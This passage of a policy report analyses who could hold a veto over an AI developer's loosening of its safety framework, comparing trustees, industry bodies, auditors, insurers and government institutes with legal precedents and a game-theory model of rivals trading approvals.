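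The company should pay the whole sum at the start, because annual instalments would give it a way to punish the trust for a refusal. The trust should not invest the money in AI companies. It would have to recruit from the small pool of experts described earlier. Part-time trustees might adopt whatever their staff recommended, so the choice of chief scientist could matter almost as much as the choice of trustees. The trustees should therefore choose the chief scientist without the company's help.

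### Trustees' duties and who can sue them

Trustees must use their powers for the trust's purpose, avoid personal conflicts of interest and take reasonable care to inform themselves. They generally must not promise how they will vote. They may take expert advice but must make the decision themselves.

In most private trusts, the people who benefit can sue trustees who neglect these duties. Anthropic's trust serves a purpose instead of named people, so its agreement has to specify who can enforce it. According to Sharma, the voting trustees, the company, the founders' company and large shareholders can. A shareholder or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and must keep it throughout the lawsuit. Amazon and Google each own more than 10% of Anthropic, but their shares probably do not count because they carry no vote on general matters. At the $1.5 trillion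 valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported before the sale, a group might need shares worth close to $100bn.

Nobody on this list represents the public. Apart from the trustees, the people who could sue would usually gain from a loosening, at least in the short run. Trustees therefore have more reason to expect a lawsuit for refusing than for agreeing. Someone physically injured after a careless agreement might sue for negligence under section 324A, the rule described earlier for people who check safety on another's behalf, but the case would be hard to win.

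The earlier model shows how this could distort a decision. Suppose a trustee expected to pay $20,000 in legal costs after refusing, and $100,000 after an agreement that led to disaster. A trustee who considered only money would agree whenever the chance of disaster was below 20%, although the right threshold for society in that example was 1%. To lower the trustee's threshold to 1%, someone else would have to cover all but $1,000 of the cost of refusing.

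An indemnity can do that. It should cover the full cost of defending a refusal made in good faith. If a trustee is sued for agreeing, it should cover their defence but leave them to pay a modest part of any damages, because complete protection would remove their last financial reason to be careful. Few people of ordinary means would serve if they had to bear the whole risk, and those who did might refuse every request. The money should come from the endowment, or from insurance the endowment buys, because the company might delay paying trustees who had just refused it.

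Delaware law lets a trust agreement excuse trustees from almost any liability except for wilful misconduct. Trustees may ask for that, but a better model is the protection the state gives directors of public benefit corporations, which must balance profit with a public purpose. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) explains that these directors meet their duty in balancing those interests if, among other things, their decision is informed and disinterested. A court applied this protection in July 2026 when it dismissed a lawsuit over a lender takeover. A trust agreement could extend the rule to trustees and define "informed" to include having read the company's test results and rerun at least one test.

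### How trustees come to agree with the company

The company can't dismiss trustees who choose their own successors, but such trustees can also preserve a bias. Once three of five trustees are too sympathetic to management, they can fill every vacancy with people who share their views. One-year terms also make it easy for them to remove a colleague who keeps objecting, by declining to renew that person's term. Non-renewable five-year terms, with one ending each year, would protect dissenters and still bring in new people.

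Anthropic has some influence over appointments too. Its founders helped select the first trustees, as Stokel-Walker notes. The board committee that receives notice of new trustees includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. The committee has no vote, but trustees might hesitate to choose someone its members disliked.

Social ties are another concern. Shah used to work at GiveWell, a charity evaluator co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's framework. Christiano was one of Anthropic's first trustees before he joined OpenAI's foundation. Neither fact is evidence of misconduct, and people who care about AI risk have often known each other for years. But under Kwak's account of cultural capture, regulators defer more readily to people from their own circle. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*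 (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, refers to "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley. Bernanke and Stubbs made their careers elsewhere, which may make them harder to persuade.

Funders could become the largest problem with civil-society trustees. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, which would come to $75bn at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Many charities and research groups that might supply trustees could hope for some of that money. A trustee with no shares in Anthropic may still run an organisation that depends on grants from the company's founders. The terms of appointment should exclude anyone whose employer has received such a grant in the past three years, and bar the employer from taking one until some years after the trustee leaves. As more charities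 receive this money, the rule will exclude more good candidates.

### Nobody elected them

A panel of trustees would decide how much danger other people should live with, but voters could not choose or remove its members. This is a serious objection even if the trustees are wise. Refusing to loosen the framework can delay a useful medicine as well as a weapon, and either agreeing or refusing would affect people in countries with no trustee on the panel.

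Supporters of concurrence can point out that voters did not choose Anthropic's founders or OpenAI's chief executive either. Trustees with this veto could not make a company build or release anything, only hold it to a promise it had already made in public, and a legislature could overrule them by changing the law. These points address the concern that trustees would seize power from the public, but trustees might still use the veto badly and remain in office. Publishing reasons for each decision would help. The trust already writes the closing commentary in Anthropic's annual *Public Benefit Report* (2026), but that would come too late to inform a decision about a particular loosening.

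Several institutions could share the appointments so that none controlled a majority. For example, a national academy of sciences, a public health association, a consumer group, a human rights organisation and a university might each name one trustee. The committee that nominates the Reuters trustees has included judges of the European Court of Human Rights and representatives of press associations. However, each institution may send someone to defend its own interests, and a company would know whom to lobby.

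Choosing trustees by lot would make lobbying less useful. The five institutions could each nominate four qualified people, and a public draw could pick five of the 20. If six of the 20 leaned towards the company, they would have about a 13% chance of getting a majority of the seats. A new draw at the end of the trustees' terms would probably correct an unlucky result, whereas a biased majority that picks its own successors can last indefinitely.

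Ordinary citizens could also take part. In 2016 and 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair spent five weekends on the country's abortion law. It recommended a more liberal law than most politicians had expected, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters backed lifting the constitutional ban. A similar assembly could meet every year or two to decide what kinds of risk are acceptable and for what benefits, though it could hardly rule on 15 technical requests a year. Trustees would then have to explain how each of their decisions followed the assembly's guidance. They would still have discretion, because an assembly cannot foresee every revision, but they would no longer rely only on their own view of what the public should accept.

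## Industry bodies: the Frontier Model Forum and a proposed standards body

If an industry body held the veto, its member companies would already employ people who can judge a developer's tests, whereas trustees would have to hire them. Members would also have a commercial reason to object when a rival drops a costly safeguard, because the rival may then release models sooner or more cheaply. But members voting on one company's request may soon want votes for their own, which gives them a reason to approve it.

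### What the Frontier Model Forum does

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, member companies fund it through fees, their representatives make up its board, and it does not lobby. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each company. Four of them had jobs in policy or public affairs.

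The Forum had revenue of $2m in the 2024 financial year and $3m in 2025. At the $400,000 per examiner assumed earlier, $3m would pay for seven and little else.

Most of the Frontier Model Forum's work on safety frameworks is guidance. It has published briefs on what a framework should contain and how to set thresholds, followed by technical reports on safeguards, outside assessments and testing for dangerous capabilities. A May 2025 brief describes emerging agreement among developers on a core threshold for biological risk. In March 2025 the members also agreed to tell one another about dangerous capabilities, threats to their models and ways around their safeguards.

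The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a framework for assessing jailbreaks, which is open for public comment until 21 December 2026. The Forum's director has also backed a formal American standard for managing frontier AI risks, and ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites outsiders to help write it.

This guidance could help an outside party decide whether to let a company loosen its safety framework. If a company wanted a higher threshold for biological weapons than its competitors had accepted, it would need to explain why. But the members may only agree on a threshold that the least careful of them will accept.

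The Forum requires applicants to show a track record of safety, but there appears to be no public record of it reviewing, rating or disciplining existing members. Its three mandates are to identify good practice, advance safety research and help share information. None would have let it stop Anthropic from removing its pause commitment in February 2026.

### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

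In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a much stronger body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. The federal government would oversee the body, industry would provide most of its money, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

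At first, developers would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The proposed body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if necessary. The essay encourages developers to adopt good safety practices but does not propose that the body approve changes to their frameworks.

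The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised the plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block a model's release from its first day. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but it didn't win enough support inside the administration. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the idea.

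Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then carried on without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies do not appear to have announced a launch by early December.

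The fullest public account of the plan is 李's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and clarify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary safety promises. The working group had not decided who could join, whether the authority would test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. It did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta.

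The work on voluntary promises comes closest to a power over safety frameworks. An authority that can decide what a promise requires could stop a company from quietly interpreting it more leniently. But no report mentions a right to block changes to the promise itself. 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* describes the planned standards as voluntary, and Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers.

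The proposed authority's leadership could be more independent than the Forum's. The working group considered Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, as scientific advisers, but had not yet approached everyone on its list. But if the authority certifies auditors, developers will have set up the body that decides who is fit to audit them.

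### What gives FINRA its force

Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private nonprofit that is funded by members' fees, writes and enforces rules, and licenses people who sell securities. The Frontier Model Forum is also funded by members' fees, but FINRA has far more power because it has legal backing.

Under the Securities Exchange Act, almost every American broker that deals with the public has to belong to FINRA, so a broker that dislikes one of its decisions can't resign and carry on trading. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it, and expulsion usually puts the firm out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) hears appeals and can punish FINRA if it fails to enforce its rules.

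FINRA also has to get the SEC's agreement before most changes to its rules take effect, which is a working example of concurrence. The SEC publishes each proposal for comment, and if it doesn't decide by the final deadline, the law treats the change as approved. Some changes, such as those to fees and administration, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. This procedure covers stricter rules as well as weaker ones, unlike the test for loosening a safety framework.

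In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body can exercise alone. If Congress made membership of an AI standards body compulsory, it would probably have to let an agency review the body's refusals too.

Members can have too much influence over such a body even when a regulator oversees it, as happened at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded shares on Nasdaq, where dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar. For 70 of them, dealers almost never used odd eighths, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed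 to police the dealers and had let them influence it too much. The NASD agreed to spend $100m on better enforcement and gave people from outside the industry more say.

The members profited from a practice that cost their customers money, and the body they controlled did not stop it. Christie and Schultz, who were university researchers, exposed the practice using public price data, and a government agency forced the change. An AI standards body without a supervising agency would have to rely on outsiders to notice such practices, and those outsiders would not have comparable public data.

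### When rivals refuse and when they trade favours

Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Elon Musk wants developers to test one another's models before release. Competitors might do this well because their engineers run similar tests, know which safeguards are expensive, and would recognise an argument their own colleagues had tried. They would also be harder to impress than trustees or insurers. But a developer asking to loosen its framework would have to show its test results and security weaknesses to the companies it least wants to see them.

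A simple example illustrates how rivals might use a veto. Suppose two developers, A and B, each want to loosen their own framework once a year and need the other's agreement. The figures are invented and are in units of $100m.

- A company that drops a safeguard saves 4 but expects to lose 1 from accidents, so it gains 3.
- Its rival loses 2, of which 1 is lost business and 1 is the expected cost of an accident that leads to lawsuits and new rules for everyone.

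The table shows what each company gains or loses in a year.

| | B agrees to A's request | B refuses A's request |
|---|---|---|
| **A agrees to B's request** | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 2, B gains 3 |
| **A refuses B's request** | A gains 3, B loses 2 | Neither gains or loses |

If the companies face this choice only once, both refuse. A does better by refusing whether B agrees (3 rather than 1) or refuses (0 rather than a loss of 2), and the same is true for B. In that case, the supporters of peer review would be right to expect strictness.

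Repetition changes the result because A can now offer B a bargain in which each agrees to the other's requests, and whoever breaks it never gets the other's agreement again. A earns 1 every year by keeping the bargain, or 3 once and nothing afterwards by breaking it.

Let *d* be the value today of receiving 1 next year. Keeping the bargain is then worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *d*). This is at least 3 when *d* is at least two-thirds, so companies that care enough about the future will let each other loosen every year. If each loosening also harms the public by 10, the public loses 20 a year while each company gains 1.

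More generally, let *G* be a company's gain from its own loosening and *L* its loss from the rival's. The companies can sustain the bargain if *G* is greater than *L* and *d* is at least *L* ÷ *G*. Mutual refusal is always possible, because neither company gains by agreeing if it expects the other to refuse. But mutual refusal can be relied on only if the bargain would fail, because *L* is at least as large as *G* or because the companies care too little about the future.

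AI developers probably care enough. Anthropic has recently been loosening its framework about 15 times a year, so the next request would be only weeks away and *d* would be close to 1.

A greater shared danger would make mutual refusal more secure. Suppose an accident at either company would hurt both so badly that each loosening carried an expected accident loss of 2 for each company, instead of 1. A company would then gain 2 from its own loosening and lose 3 from its rival's. If both loosened, each would be worse off by 1, so they would have no bargain to make. In this example, mutual refusal becomes secure once the expected accident loss to each company reaches 1.5 per loosening.

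In the model, rivals can also be too strict. If a loosening carried no risk, A would still lose 1 in business when B's request went through, so in a single round it would refuse. A rival's vote therefore depends on how the change would affect the rival, which may have little to do with whether the change is safe.

If six companies voted, requiring unanimity would make it harder to trade favours, because one strict company could block every deal. Under majority rule, four companies could approve one another's requests and ignore the other two. Secret ballots would make it harder for companies to check whether a partner had kept its side of a deal, but outsiders would also learn less about how each company voted.

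The American car industry faced an accusation of this kind. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay equipment that would reduce air pollution. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing and promised not to restrain competition in developing the equipment. If the allegation was right, they had used a joint programme on a safety problem to make sure none of them moved faster than the others.

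### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

American nuclear operators come closest to the version of the game in which the players share a large danger. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 convinced them that one company's accident could put them all out of business, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. *Hostages of Each Other*, by Joseph Rees, is a 1994 history of INPO.

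INPO sends a team, including engineers from other operators, to inspect each plant about every two years, then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The public never sees the ratings, but Rees describes a yearly meeting where the industry's chief executives see every company's scores by name. Executives with bad scores are ashamed in front of the peers whose opinion matters most to them. Insurers also consider the ratings.

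In 2010, INPO's president told the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical nuclear plant had shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s and now usually had no such shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation exposure had also been six times higher then. These are large improvements, but there was no comparison group of plants outside INPO, and over the same period the NRC tightened its rules and operators learned from experience.

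One case suggests that INPO needed the NRC's power to get a company to act. According to Rees, INPO had warned for years about poor management at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and its two top executives soon left. The NRC also has to approve any weakening of a plant's emergency plan, so INPO never has to make that decision.

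INPO had roughly 400 staff and a budget of about $100m in 2010, more than 30 times the Frontier Model Forum's recent revenue.

The chemical industry had a much weaker arrangement. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American manufacturers adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. Their trade association required members to commit to it but had no explicit penalties for those who fell short.

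Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering about 3,600 chemical facilities owned by roughly 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with worse records were more likely to join. The programme did not make members improve faster than non-members, and by some measures they improved more slowly.

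Membership was voluntary, so members and non-members may have differed in ways that were not recorded. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study of plants from 1988 to 2001, and found that the programme raised members' toxic air pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants. However, their separate study of accidents found that the programme reduced accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants.

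The two results fit the game fairly well. Gradual pollution from one plant does little damage to the rest of the industry, but an explosion makes people afraid of every chemical company. On this evidence, an AI industry body might refuse changes that made a conspicuous disaster more likely, such as weaker protection against biological weapons. It would be a poor judge of changes whose harm would build up slowly or be hard to trace to a developer, such as less disclosure, which every member might welcome.

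AI developers also compete more directly than nuclear operators do. When INPO began, most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, so one operator gained little from another's misfortune and lost little by sharing its best methods. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, compete for the same customers.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times its losses. If five developers refused to let a sixth relax a safeguard, the sixth developer's next model might be late or cost more to run, and it could argue that its rivals had agreed to hold it back. Its claim might be weaker if it had freely accepted the veto, but customers and the government could still object.

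Concern for safety is not automatically a defence against antitrust claims. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to dangerous work. In 1988 it denied antitrust immunity to a maker of steel electrical conduit that had helped pack a safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire code. Courts accept that private standards can benefit the public, but expect procedures that stop companies with a financial interest from controlling the result.

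Antitrust law treats an industry body more favourably if a government agency supervises it. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a securities dealer sue the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to him without giving him a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that kind of order. In 1975 the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions from an antitrust claim because the SEC did have power over them. The planned AI authority loses this protection by going ahead without the government.

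Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust cases may deter developers even from cooperation that clearly benefits the public. A shorter Lawfare article from March 2026 proposes legislation and regulatory safe harbours for responsible coordination. A later Lawfare article describes a coordinated pause as the most acute form of the problem. A veto over one company's framework raises a similar difficulty, since rivals would decide when that company could move ahead.

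No antitrust exemption for joint decisions about safety frameworks appears to exist yet. A 2004 law limits successful plaintiffs to their actual losses when they sue a standards organisation that has notified the government of its work. The law covers only organisations with open procedures and a balance of interests, and does not protect the companies that take part. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a defence for some voluntary agreements made under government supervision, and might cover an AI agreement if the administration wanted one.

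An industry body could reduce the risk, and make it harder to trade favours, by keeping competitors out of the vote. Developers' engineers could explain the technical evidence to a panel of independent experts, who would apply published criteria and hear an appeal from the applicant. Hassabis's proposed board would include independent experts, but they would need a majority on these decisions, and the companies should not be able to dismiss them.

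### A standard-setter's liability

In August 1984, William Snyder had heart surgery in New Jersey and received blood infected with HIV. No direct test for the virus was available, but some experts had recommended testing donors for signs of past hepatitis B, which many people at high risk of AIDS had had. The American Association of Blood Banks, which set the industry's standards, had opposed requiring that test.

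In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict that the association was negligent and 30% responsible for Snyder's infection, although it had never treated him or handled the blood he received. The association inspected and accredited blood banks, and state regulators, hospitals and patients relied on its standards. It also represented blood banks' interests, so the court refused to give it the legal immunity of a government agency.

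An AI industry body that agreed to drop a safeguard would be at least as closely involved in the harm that followed, because it would have made a decision about one company, at that company's request, after seeing its evidence. But courts in other states may disagree. In 1999 a California appeals court ruled for the same association in a similar case, partly because experts were still debating the science when the association made its decision. Most of the leading AI developers are based in California, and their experts also disagree about the risks.

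The New Jersey court gave weight to the association's control over its industry. An advisory group like the Frontier Model Forum therefore faces less risk of liability than a body whose consent developers need. FINRA avoids this risk because courts generally give it complete immunity from private lawsuits over its regulatory work, which it does under the SEC's supervision. If Congress gave an AI body similar powers, it would probably also shield that body from most liability.

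A private body with a veto could be sued but might have little money to pay damages. Its members could promise to cover any judgment against it in equal shares. A $600m judgment would then cost each of six developers $100m, including those that had only voted for a rival's request. In the game, this would raise *L*, what each company loses by letting its rival loosen. It would also lower *G*, since a company would pay a share of the damages after its own accidents. Members would therefore have less reason to trade favours.

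## Making the choice: comparing, combining and checking the candidates

A promise to share damages would make an industry body stricter, but its members would still fund it and fill its board. The other four candidates also have weaknesses. In the table, "high" is good for independence and expertise but bad for capture risk. For liability exposure, both extremes are bad.

| Candidate | Independence | Expertise | Liability exposure | Capture risk |
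|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | High towards the company, low towards its own government | High at AISI, but CAISI has too little money to match it | Very low, because the law mostly shields policy judgements | Medium: companies lobby politicians, and delegating tests erodes staff knowledge |
| Auditor or evaluator | Low if the company chooses and pays it | High on tests, but it rarely decides how much risk is acceptable | Medium: injured people can sue but may wait years for a result | High if a few developers provide most of its income |
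| Insurer | Medium: one premium hardly matters, but the client can switch | Low: it has no past AI catastrophe to learn from | Medium: it pays victims, but only up to a limit far below the possible damage | Medium: rivals can win clients by being lenient |
| Trustees | High if they have their own money and nobody can overrule them | Low unless they hire scientists | Low, and a refusal is more likely than an agreement to bring a lawsuit | Medium: they pick their successors and may know the founders socially |
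| Industry body | Low: the companies fund and govern it | High, thanks to members' engineers | Medium, but it may have little money to pay damages | High: members can trade approvals |

### Why adding up scores misleads

Turning these ratings into numbers and adding them up can rank candidates wrongly, because a party can stop a dangerous loosening only if it both notices the danger and is willing to refuse. Suppose an auditor notices 95% of dangerous requests but, fearing for its fees, refuses only 30% of those it notices. It stops 28.5% of them. A less expert panel that notices 60% and refuses 60% of those stops 36%, yet adding the percentages would put the auditor ahead by 125 to 120. Even if the auditor noticed every dangerous request, it would stop only 30%, because more expertise would not make it more willing to refuse.

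A total also depends on how much weight each test gets. The scores below are invented but roughly follow the table above. Ten is the best score in every column, so a high score for capture means a low risk of capture.

| Candidate | Independence | Expertise | Liability | Capture | Total | Total if independence counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 21 | 24 |
| Insurer | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 20 | 26 |
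| Government institute | 6 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 19 | 25 |
| Trustees | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 18 | 27 |
| Industry body | 1 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 17 |

With equal weights, the auditor ranks first and the trustees fourth. If independence counts double, they swap places. A company that wanted a friendly auditor could easily find weights that put one first, and could plausibly defend them.

Minimum standards avoid this problem, because a high score on one test can't make up for failing another. If the party needs at least 5 for both independence and expertise, only the government institute qualifies. If it needs at least 5 on every test, no candidate qualifies, but that result is still useful because each failure shows something the company could fix. Central payment and random assignment would make an auditor more independent, and a scientific staff would give trustees more expertise.

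Whoever makes the choice should set the minimums before looking at the candidates, because people can argue about minimums just as they can about weights. Weights can then help to choose among the candidates that pass. The minimums should also depend on the request, because some requests call for scientific judgment and others for the ability to say no to someone powerful.

### Correcting a badly specified threshold

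It can be hard to tell a correction from a convenient loosening, as with Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote its policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier version of this threshold. It admitted that ruling this out required relying on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The July 2026 revision addressed a different case, in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would be without them, but the overall pace stays the same or slows because other sources of progress are running out. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which is meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement. That argument is reasonable, but if the old wording could have covered this case, the revision loosened the framework at a delicate moment.

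The revision took effect on 8 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which requires AI progress to double in speed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, concluded from its later public report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, which she gives as a personal view in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

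In November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. To its credit, the company therefore did not use the new wording to avoid the rule for long. But an outside party asked to agree in early July would have had to judge a correction to a rule whose threshold the company was about to meet.

An independent evaluator would be the best party for this request, because the main question is whether the new wording still catches the danger the old wording was meant to catch. An insurer could not price the difference between the two wordings. Trustees would probably adopt their scientists' view. An industry body would understand the question, but its members might all like a threshold that takes longer to reach.

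METR already has much of the access it would need. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has started to receive employee-like access, and the company also works with SecureBio and Accenture. Before agreeing to a change, the evaluator should ask how the company's current models and the next one in training would be classified under the old and new wording. If a model would count as dangerous only under the old wording, the company should keep the old safeguards on that model until the evaluator has examined it separately.

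The evaluator should be able to answer within a few weeks, since a mistaken refusal would leave staff working under a rule they know is wrong. If the revision turns out to accept more danger as well as measure it better, the evaluator should pass the request to someone else.

### Dropping a security standard because a rival has none

Suppose a developer has promised to protect its model's weights against government-backed thieves, while a rival with an equally capable model has made no such promise. The developer asks to drop the standard, arguing that thieves will steal the rival's model instead, so its own expensive protection does the public little good.

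The argument is partly right. Suppose thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing the developer's model if the developer keeps the standard and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Without a rival, dropping the standard would raise the risk by 15 percentage points. If there is also a rival whose model has a 30% chance of being stolen, the chance that thieves get at least one of the models is 33.5% with the standard (1 − 0.95 × 0.7) and 44% without it (1 − 0.8 × 0.7), an increase of 10.5 points.

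On these invented figures, the rival's carelessness removes less than a third of the standard's value. The standard would become worthless only if thieves were certain to steal the rival's model. The calculation treats the two thefts as independent and assumes that a second stolen model would do no further harm. If a second theft would do more harm, or if the rival's model is less capable, the standard is worth more.

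The outside party therefore needs to know how well the rival protects its model and how capable that model is. The developer may not know, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack such information. An auditor that works for both companies might know, but it would normally owe each client confidentiality, so it could not use one client's secrets to judge the other's request. Members of an industry body also have reason to approve dropping the standard if they would like to drop it themselves. An insurer may worry less about lawsuits once rivals do without the standard.

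A well-funded government institute would be the best choice. It can make access agreements with both developers and ask its country's intelligence agencies who is trying to steal the models. Its government also has a strong interest in keeping the models out of foreign hands, which should make the institute careful about this kind of request. Britain's AISI comes closest today. It would need help from security specialists, since testing a model's abilities is different from testing the security around it. Both developers would also have to agree to be inspected, and the rival may see no reason to.

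If the institute cannot get the facts about the rival, the standard should stay. If the institute agrees, its consent should expire after perhaps six months, and the standard should return sooner if the rival adopts one. A body whose consent both companies needed could do better, because it could press the rival to improve. Anthropic's policy suggests that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers.

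### Relaxing safeguards at a government's request

Now suppose a defence ministry asks a developer to switch off some of the safeguards on the ministry's copy of a model. The government institute that was well placed to judge the security request would be a poor judge of this one, because its own government wants it approved.

CAISI might put up little resistance to such a request. It is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But in November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that its staff were informally reporting to a White House office. Its director, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months in the job (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and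 has stopped publishing its research. If CAISI approved a request from the Pentagon, outsiders could not tell whether its scientists had been persuaded or its managers had been ordered to approve it.

An institute in another country would be freer to refuse, but not entirely free. If AISI blocked a request from the Pentagon, Britain would be obstructing its closest ally's armed forces, and ministers would probably want a say.

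Private firms have to think about government customers too. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an August ruling in the dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use. The judge held that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but could not punish the company by labelling it a supply-chain risk and telling military contractors to avoid it. In September, however, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). An auditor with large federal contracts would take that into account. An insurer might have less to lose by agreeing than it seems, since its policies probably exclude warlike acts anyway. The members of an industry body may be bidding for the same military contract.

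Trustees with their own endowment are the best choice for this request because they have nothing to sell to the government. They should take technical advice from an evaluator that also receives no money from the government. Having trustees may make it easier for the company to resist the request, since a chief executive who cannot agree alone is harder to threaten.

Some of these requests will deserve approval. A biodefence laboratory may need answers that a model's filters normally block, and Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from its filters. Trustees could approve such a request for named users, with an end date and usage logs. They should be much more reluctant to approve a general exemption for a whole department.

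Secrecy is a harder problem because the trustees need security clearances to see classified reasons, and the government grants those clearances and can withdraw them. The contract should treat a request as refused if the government won't show the reasons to at least two trustees. It should also distinguish requests from lawful orders, which no private veto can cancel. The company could still promise to tell the trustees about an order where the law allows, and to challenge it in court if they ask.

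### A technical opinion from one body, consent from another

It is safer for one body to receive every request and decide who should advise on it than for the framework to name a different party for each kind of request. With separate parties, the company could choose who decides by changing how it describes the request, for example by presenting a military exemption as a technical correction.

The most promising combination is for an evaluator to report how dangerous a change would be and for trustees to decide whether to agree to it. The evaluator can then call a change risky without having to block it, and the trustees don't have to make the scientific assessment themselves. Only the trustees have a veto, so a good change doesn't need the agreement of two bodies.

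The combination works only if the opinion is good and arrives in time. Anthropic's current procedure for Risk Reports would be too slow. The company sends a report to outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, then gives the reviewers 30 days, so the trustees might decide before they read the review. Anthropic says it may later require reviews to be finished first, and a concurrence clause should require that from the start.

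Suppose the evaluator misses the danger in 10% of bad requests, and the trustees agree to 90% of the bad requests it cleared and 5% of those it warned about. The trustees then approve 13.5% of all bad requests (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05), and two-thirds of those approvals are for requests the evaluator wrongly cleared. If the trustees also consulted a second, equally good evaluator whose errors were independent, and heeded a warning from either, they would approve about 6% of bad requests. On these figures, paying for a second evaluator would do more good than paying for wiser trustees.

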